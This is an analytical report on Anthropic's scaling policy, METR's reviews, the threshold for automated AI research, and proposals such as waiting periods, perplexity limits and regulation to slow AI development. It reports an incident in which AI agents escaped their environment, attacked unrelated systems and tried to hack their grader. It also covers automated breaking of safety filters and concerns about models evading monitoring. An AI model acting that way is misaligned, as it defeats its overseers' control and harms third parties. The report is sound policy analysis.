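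These are good rules, but reviews that the policy doesn't require can have weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto publication of their review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish is less independent than the policy intends mandatory reviewers to be. METR expects different terms in future, and Anthropic has since committed to giving independent evaluators a place inside the company.

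### Progress on the Roadmap

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap turns the company's own plans into goals, most of them with dates. Anthropic updated it on 19 October 2026:

| Goal | Target date | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the first phase of two experimental security projects | 30 September 2026, moved from 15 May | Broadly achieved, according to Anthropic |
| Find weaknesses in safeguards better than outside hackers do | 1 January 2027 | Finished early |
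| Keep central records of AI development and have AI analyse them | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Investigate attacks on its systems with little or no human help | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Make most of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added |
| Uphold Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave | None now | Retired |
| Improve the rules for keeping data | None now | First report finished in March, follow-up goal dropped in May |

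Anthropic also counted a July policy document as meeting its goal of producing a roadmap for governments, and set two new policy goals. One is to propose, by 15 December, how governments could help independent evaluators get deeper access.

The clearest success was in testing safeguards. Anthropic had been paying outside hackers to get past its filters for biological weapons questions. It built an automated system to do the same and compared the two on 8 questions across 3 generations of filters, for 24 comparisons in total. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the hackers had weeks or months. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that in February the company had only moderate confidence of reaching this goal by January.

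This result is encouraging for defence because Anthropic can now find weaknesses before it releases a filter. But if an automated system can break a filter in two days, a state with a similarly capable model might be able to do it too.

The security projects mostly produced prototypes rather than working protections. One project tested the effects of doing Anthropic's most important work on networks cut off from the outside world. In May, Anthropic doubted that this was feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built trial environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon. It had not focused on corresponding physical security, such as guards and locks.

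The other project checks that output attributed to a model came from that model. This matters for automated research because an attacker, or an AI system, could otherwise tamper with what one model passes to another. A prototype now runs on Anthropic's live systems. Anthropic has also begun signing all its internal model traffic so that it can detect changes, and this has already exposed one rare, harmless fault.

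The alignment goal is the most worrying entry. Anthropic had done much of what it promised, including publishing an up-to-date constitution and using evidence from inside its models in recent safety assessments. But it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended. It also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That may mean the existing reviews work well, or that the reviews and the check miss the same problems.

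The Roadmap has no dated goal for alignment, only a promise to keep the public constitution up to date. Anthropic says it is thinking about which alignment goals would be most useful. The timing is poor, since Anthropic declared three weeks later that it had met the threshold for automated research. The broad security improvements, which matter most against theft, aren't due until about eight months after that declaration.

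### February 2026: sixteen people and a test that was too easy

Anthropic also used to have a lower threshold, for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold. But Anthropic acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like.

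Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the lower threshold in version 3.0 of the policy. The company still has to analyse the risk of misalignment in any model that it relies on heavily, which was the threshold's main consequence. But the change removed an early signal that research was becoming automated, and Anthropic writes in the new policy that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds.

The February Risk Report rated the risk from automated research as very low because Opus 4.6 was not close to automating Anthropic's work. The test results gave limited support to this conclusion. On one set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have shown that a model was weaker than an entry-level researcher, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. On another set, it had nearly reached the maximum score.

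Anthropic therefore relied partly on a survey of 16 technical staff. None of them thought that Opus 4.6, with better software around it, was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Staff said the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and lacked the company knowledge needed to set priorities. They estimated that it increased their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

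METR (2026) reviewed the section and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The sample was small, the questions were crude, and METR's earlier research had shown that people judge such things badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". All 15 actual answers were negative, but even if they came from a random sample, as many as 18% of the staff could still have disagreed.

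METR's most important objection was that research could speed up a great deal before AI replaced anyone. The survey's figures make this plausible, since the median respondent felt twice as productive, which by Greenblatt's rule would make research about 1.5 times as fast. People overestimate such gains, and Anthropic's measurements showed steady progress over the previous year, though it had little confidence in them. But a survey about replacing junior staff couldn't show whether progress was accelerating, which was what the new threshold measured.

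METR still agreed that the risk was very low. By May, METR had tested Opus 4.6 further, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated a key domain. This is reasonable evidence about a model that many people had used for months. Such evidence would not be available for an unreleased model in its first weeks of use inside a company, when automated research would be hardest for outsiders to notice.

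METR wrote an updated version of the review after Anthropic proposed changes to the report, and again found the support inadequate.

### August to November 2026: almost a factor of two

The August report covered models up to 15 July, including "Model 2", an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from very low to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because models had reached the top of its best tests.

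METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models covered in the report was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to give a company time to prepare, so a model can cross it while the immediate danger is still small.

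The hardest judgment in the August report was whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. It gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

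METR was right, because no measurement of research speed is accurate enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's own later estimate for Anthropic had a range of 1.3 to 3. A reader of the public report would have thought the company was safely below the threshold, when its staff thought it might be above it.

Anthropic's public statements then changed quickly. The table includes a September estimate that Mowshowitz quotes and November statements that Cotra and Zinner quote.

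| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| February | Progress has been fairly steady for about a year |
| August | AI speeds up research significantly, but not yet twofold |
| September | The speed-up is at least 1.5 times |
| Early November | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | The company has met it, based on what it expects from future models |

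The last two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other about the company's overall pace. Four days before the declaration, on 6 November, Cotra had argued that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, and its chair Max Tegmark criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

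Whether the threshold applies to a model or to a company's pace could matter for outside review. Anthropic must seek a full review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic maintains that no existing model has crossed it, the company could argue that its next report, due by mid-February 2027, doesn't need a full review. That would defeat the purpose of the rule. Anthropic could avoid this by treating its November declaration as enough to require a review.

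Voluntary reports have still made public much that outsiders would not otherwise know. The commentator Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of such reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming information that it didn't have to disclose. He also wants Congress to see the full evidence behind METR's November findings, most of which Anthropic redacted, and supports a proposal to subpoena it.

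### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptably low. In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with its Roadmap, whose goals "are not hard commitments".

The objection is that a promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping would be expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise just as that time was approaching. Anthropic now sets its own goals, grades itself on them and can change them. It says it will try not to make a goal easier merely because it can't reach it, but outsiders often can't tell whether it changed a goal for that reason or because it genuinely changed its mind.

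Anthropic replies that one company can't control the risk from the whole industry. If the most careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would determine how fast the industry moves, and the careful developer could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote in February that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

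Anthropic gives two further reasons. Thresholds were much harder to judge than it had expected, so crossing one did little to persuade other companies or governments to act. Some of the protections the old policy would have required might also be impossible for a single company to put in place. Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining those protections weakly enough to meet them, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

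The reply is strongest when several companies are about equally advanced. If one of them spends six months on better security and the others don't, the world gets the same dangerous abilities at about the same time, from companies that may be less careful.

One company's restraint can still reduce the risk. Suppose three companies each have a 10% chance of having their best model stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one model is stolen is about 27%. If one company doesn't build such a model, the chance falls to 19%, which is a real improvement but may still be far too high. That improvement would have to be weighed against whatever safety research the company could no longer do.

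Anthropic's experience shows that binding commitments can work. The company credits its old policy with pushing it to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons, and it put those filters into use in May 2025. It hopes that public goals will create the same pressure. So far, it has reached one difficult goal early but let its alignment goal lapse.

The company has kept a version of the old promise for two situations. If it is confident that other leading developers are following its recommendations for the industry, it will aim to follow them too. If it has a model that crosses the research threshold, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It also says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, and it clarified in April that nothing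 in the policy prevents one.

Neither situation seems to hold in late 2026. No independent body confirms that the other developers meet Anthropic's recommendations. There is also no clear evidence that Anthropic is far ahead, since it and OpenAI solved the same famous mathematics problem on the same day, 23 November. For now, the old promise therefore mostly doesn't apply.

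## Whether to slow AI development before research is automated

Faster AI research would be a risk in itself because it would leave less time to prepare for each new ability. If the pace doubled, AI companies, lawmakers, independent testers and the people who repair vulnerable software would all have half as long to prepare.

Lawmakers have the most trouble keeping up. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the Act's duties for high-risk systems have been postponed until December 2027. If AI advanced at twice its old pace over that whole period, it would make more than 13 years' worth of progress before those duties began. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings*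 who takes a full day to say hello.

The argument for slowing AI development is weaker for work that AI can also speed up. Anthropic's automated system now finds weaknesses in safeguards in a day or two, while outside hackers took weeks. If all safety work sped up as much as AI research did, a faster pace would do little harm. But legislators and voters will still work at human speed, and people still have to check what AI agents report about their own experiments.

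People have proposed slowing AI since at least 2023. In the September essay, Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense then, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous models from the weak ones available. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have something to study. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk.

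An incident in August also influenced Amodei. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of more capable agents, no better aligned, could take over computers across the internet.

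### The July letter and Amodei's plan

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", where "frontier" means the most advanced models. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. The number of signatories later grew to 1,386.

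The signatories want the world to be able to slow AI development later, which they think it can't do now. They aren't asking for an immediate pause. One of them warns in a comment that a badly designed system could make things worse. They say they are asking a government because every company and country is under strong pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both held back, but each does best for itself by carrying on.

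Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Next, democratic governments and companies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, they try to bring in authoritarian governments. Amodei notes that companies can't legally coordinate in some of these ways without government support. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

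In November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

Of the proposed measures, a waiting period bears most directly on automated research. A company could not use a much more capable model to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing it, and a government agency could extend the wait. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls "full RSI", in which models build their successors without any human intervention or understanding.

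Waiting after a training run, rather than before it, has the advantage that the company can study the new model, instead of only its older ones, before using it to help build anything. But the rule would apply only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a developer might avoid it by making many small improvements. Someone inside the company would also have to check that researchers weren't using the new model early, which is a good reason to combine the rule with embedded evaluators.

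### How much time these measures would buy

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development to estimate what such measures would achieve. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

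| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to later milestones |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work; 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work; 126 days for superintelligence, with a 60-day wait |
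| One six-week delay to pretraining | Not given | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement. The two analyses also aren't independent, since they share a model that badly underestimated how much AI would speed up research by November.

The delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach dangerous levels of ability. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, but the company would lose all 84 only if its research stopped during each wait. In Gould and Bostock's results, lengthening the wait from 14 to 60 days adds about two days of delay for each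 extra day of waiting. If that ratio held for longer waits, delaying superintelligence by one year, the low end of what Amodei hopes for, would require a wait of about six months.

The pretraining delay achieves even less. On the median estimate, postponing pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only about two days, because Anthropic's researchers keep finding better algorithms in the meantime and the January run will benefit from them. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates this effect.

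One company therefore can't give the world much more time by postponing a training run, but it can use the weeks well. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The estimate also weakens the common excuse that caution would leave a company far behind. If six weeks of caution sets its technology back by only two or three days, it can be much more cautious in this way, though it may lose sales while customers wait for the new model.

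Lifland wants far stronger measures. He doubts that developers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, and thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. It also favours limiting the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Unlike a waiting period, which affects only which model helps with the research, these limits would affect the research itself.

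### A limit based on perplexity

OpenAI has proposed limiting how capable models become instead of how soon companies can use them. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

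The yardstick, suggested by Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of a text, called a token. Its perplexity on a text of *n* tokens is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*)

where *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came first, and so on. If it gave three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better. The expression inside the outer brackets is the pretraining loss, so perplexity and loss always rank models in the same order.

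Limiting models by perplexity has some advantages. Perplexity keeps falling after models have reached top scores on ordinary tests. A limit on computing power would miss better algorithms, which account for much of the recent progress, but a perplexity limit would capture at least those that improve pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by a METR employee that makes this point.

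凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports three objections to a perplexity limit that Kaplan made on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December. First, perplexity doesn't capture what models learn from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3 but scored only 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, developers could easily make their loss look worse without making the model less capable. Third, the limit would give developers a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

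*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an example of how a developer could game the perplexity measure. The developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. This model would have a high perplexity because it would be bad at predicting ordinary text, but it could still do dangerous research.

Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity ignores progress outside pretraining. He had also acknowledged that it is hard to compare between companies, because models divide text into tokens differently and each company has measured its models on its own data. An independent body could remove much of this difficulty by testing every model on the same secret text and scoring it per character. Such a test wouldn't show how low perplexity can go, which Pachocki notes is unknown. A perplexity score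 also doesn't show what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a network.

Kaplan would add three measures: overall ability after training, ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers but harder to turn into a rule. When METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on which reasonable method was used, and a company facing a legal limit would argue for whichever method favoured it.

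OpenAI hasn't proposed a level for the first limit, anyone to enforce it or a penalty for crossing it, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That fairly describes the current text, though the companies could still agree on a number. Pachocki has also given up some commercial secrecy by publishing OpenAI's figures, and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's.

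### Whether AI companies should help write the rules

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that companies shape regulation to suit themselves, often at the expense of smaller competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf shares some of this distrust but wants regulation. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to giving so much influence to the head of the company that is winning that competition.

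Some of Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic. A large company can pay for audits much more easily than a new one, and the tighter chip controls he supports would hold back Chinese competitors. Other proposals don't fit the charge of regulatory capture well. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and doesn't want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from lawsuits. A waiting period for much more capable models would also mainly restrict the leading companies, including Anthropic. Legislators can reduce the danger of capture by exempting small developers and giving the decisions to an agency that doesn't depend on the companies for its expertise.

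Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants people who put safety first to stop working for frontier AI companies. He made the appeal in October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). The drawback is that the remaining staff might be less careful, and fewer people would be able to notice a dangerous project or sign the next letter. But leaving can put pressure on a company only while it needs the employees who leave, so anyone who plans to leave if things get worse has a reason not to wait too long.

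### Losing to less careful developers

The strongest practical argument against slowing down is that others will continue. Amodei himself rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. If the leading American company were six months ahead of its closest Chinese competitor and held back for four months while the competitor kept going at the same pace, the American company's lead would shrink to two months. It would then have less room for caution at the most dangerous stage.

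If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones probably would too, to some extent. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that limits on American companies would also hold back Chinese ones, which learn from American models by distillation (training a model on another model's answers) and could steal algorithms. This effect weakens as Chinese developers produce more ideas of their own, and it would not restrain an American company that ignored the limits.

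Even the AI Futures Project accepts part of the competition argument. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the project would have the United States resume development, as slowly as it could without losing. It therefore disagrees with Amodei mostly about what to try first. Amodei expects to make the risks very small without relying much on an international agreement, while Lifland thinks one is probably necessary because the American lead is far shorter than the time safety research needs.

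In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and, as Amodei notes, took steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents. In November President Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

### Resilience instead of limits

Those who expect research to be automated slowly see less need to hold development back. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, making society better able to withstand harm from any source through measures such as more secure software, better detection of disease outbreaks and institutions that can respond quickly. They worry that strict limits on who may develop AI would concentrate power in a few organisations, making a failure at any of them more serious.

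The great advantage of resilience is that it works against developers who ignore the rules, including foreign governments and thieves. It is less reassuring if AI improves very quickly, because hospitals, power companies and government offices take years to replace their systems. It would also do little about a company whose models had begun to build their successors in ways nobody there understood, a case that even Narayanan wants to regulate.

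### What the law covers inside a company

Most AI regulation applies when a company releases a product. Automated research could begin months earlier, with a model that only the company's own staff can use.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These include the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months, and report serious safety incidents. The law protects certain employees who report dangers.

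The law doesn't let the state stop a project, however. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, so a company might automate much of its research with a model that falls outside the definition.

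The EU's AI Act has a different gap, because its duties for general-purpose models generally depend on a company placing the model on the European market. A recital, which guides how courts read the law, excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. The Act might therefore not cover "Model 2", the internal model that Anthropic had no plans to release. A regulator could argue, however, that a model used to build a company's next product is essential to that product.

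The EU's voluntary code of practice goes somewhat further for models that companies do sell in Europe. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and should consider, among other capabilities, whether the model can automate AI research. This is useful, but a company could still use its most capable model only internally.

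The United States has no comparable federal law. Amodei's outline isn't yet a bill, and the three existing bills he endorses in the essay are part of his answer to competition from China. The government has still delayed models by other means. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 (Fortune, 2026). Officials can evidently act quickly when a release worries them, but it is much less clear that they would know about a dangerous model that a company hadn't released.

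### Measures that make sense on either forecast

Governments can act without deciding which forecast is right, because some measures would be valuable if AI research is automated in 2027 and would have few drawbacks if it takes until 2040.

| Measure | Benefit if automation comes soon | Benefit if it comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Regular public figures on research inside AI companies | Earlier warning of an acceleration | Evidence against unnecessary restrictions |
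| Evaluators inside companies, with protection for staff who report dangers | Outside knowledge of unreleased models | Independent checks on companies' claims |
| Risk assessments for internal use, whatever computing power a model needed | No gap between training and release | Better records of accidents and near misses |
| Stronger security for models and ordinary software | Fewer stolen models and successful attacks | Protection from ordinary crime |
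| A legal power to slow development, with clear conditions for using it | Action within weeks instead of years | A power that nobody needs to use |

Anthropic has begun publishing figures on AI's share of its research, its use of computing power and how well people oversee its agents. Governments could require the same figures from every large developer, using common definitions, so that a change at one company would be visible in comparison with the others.

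The value of a long pause depends heavily on how soon research will be automated. A pause might provide the only chance to finish important safety work if automation is a year away, but would delay medical and economic benefits for little gain in safety if it is decades away.

The case for a waiting period depends much less on the forecast than it seems to. Developers would have to wait before using a new model to improve other models, but doctors, engineers and other customers could use it immediately. If the new model barely speeds up AI research, developers lose almost nothing by using the old one for another two or three months. If it speeds up research a great deal, they lose much more, but that acceleration is a strong reason to slow down. Anthropic's 14-day trial could show which is true if the company published how much more its researchers achieved once they could use the new model.
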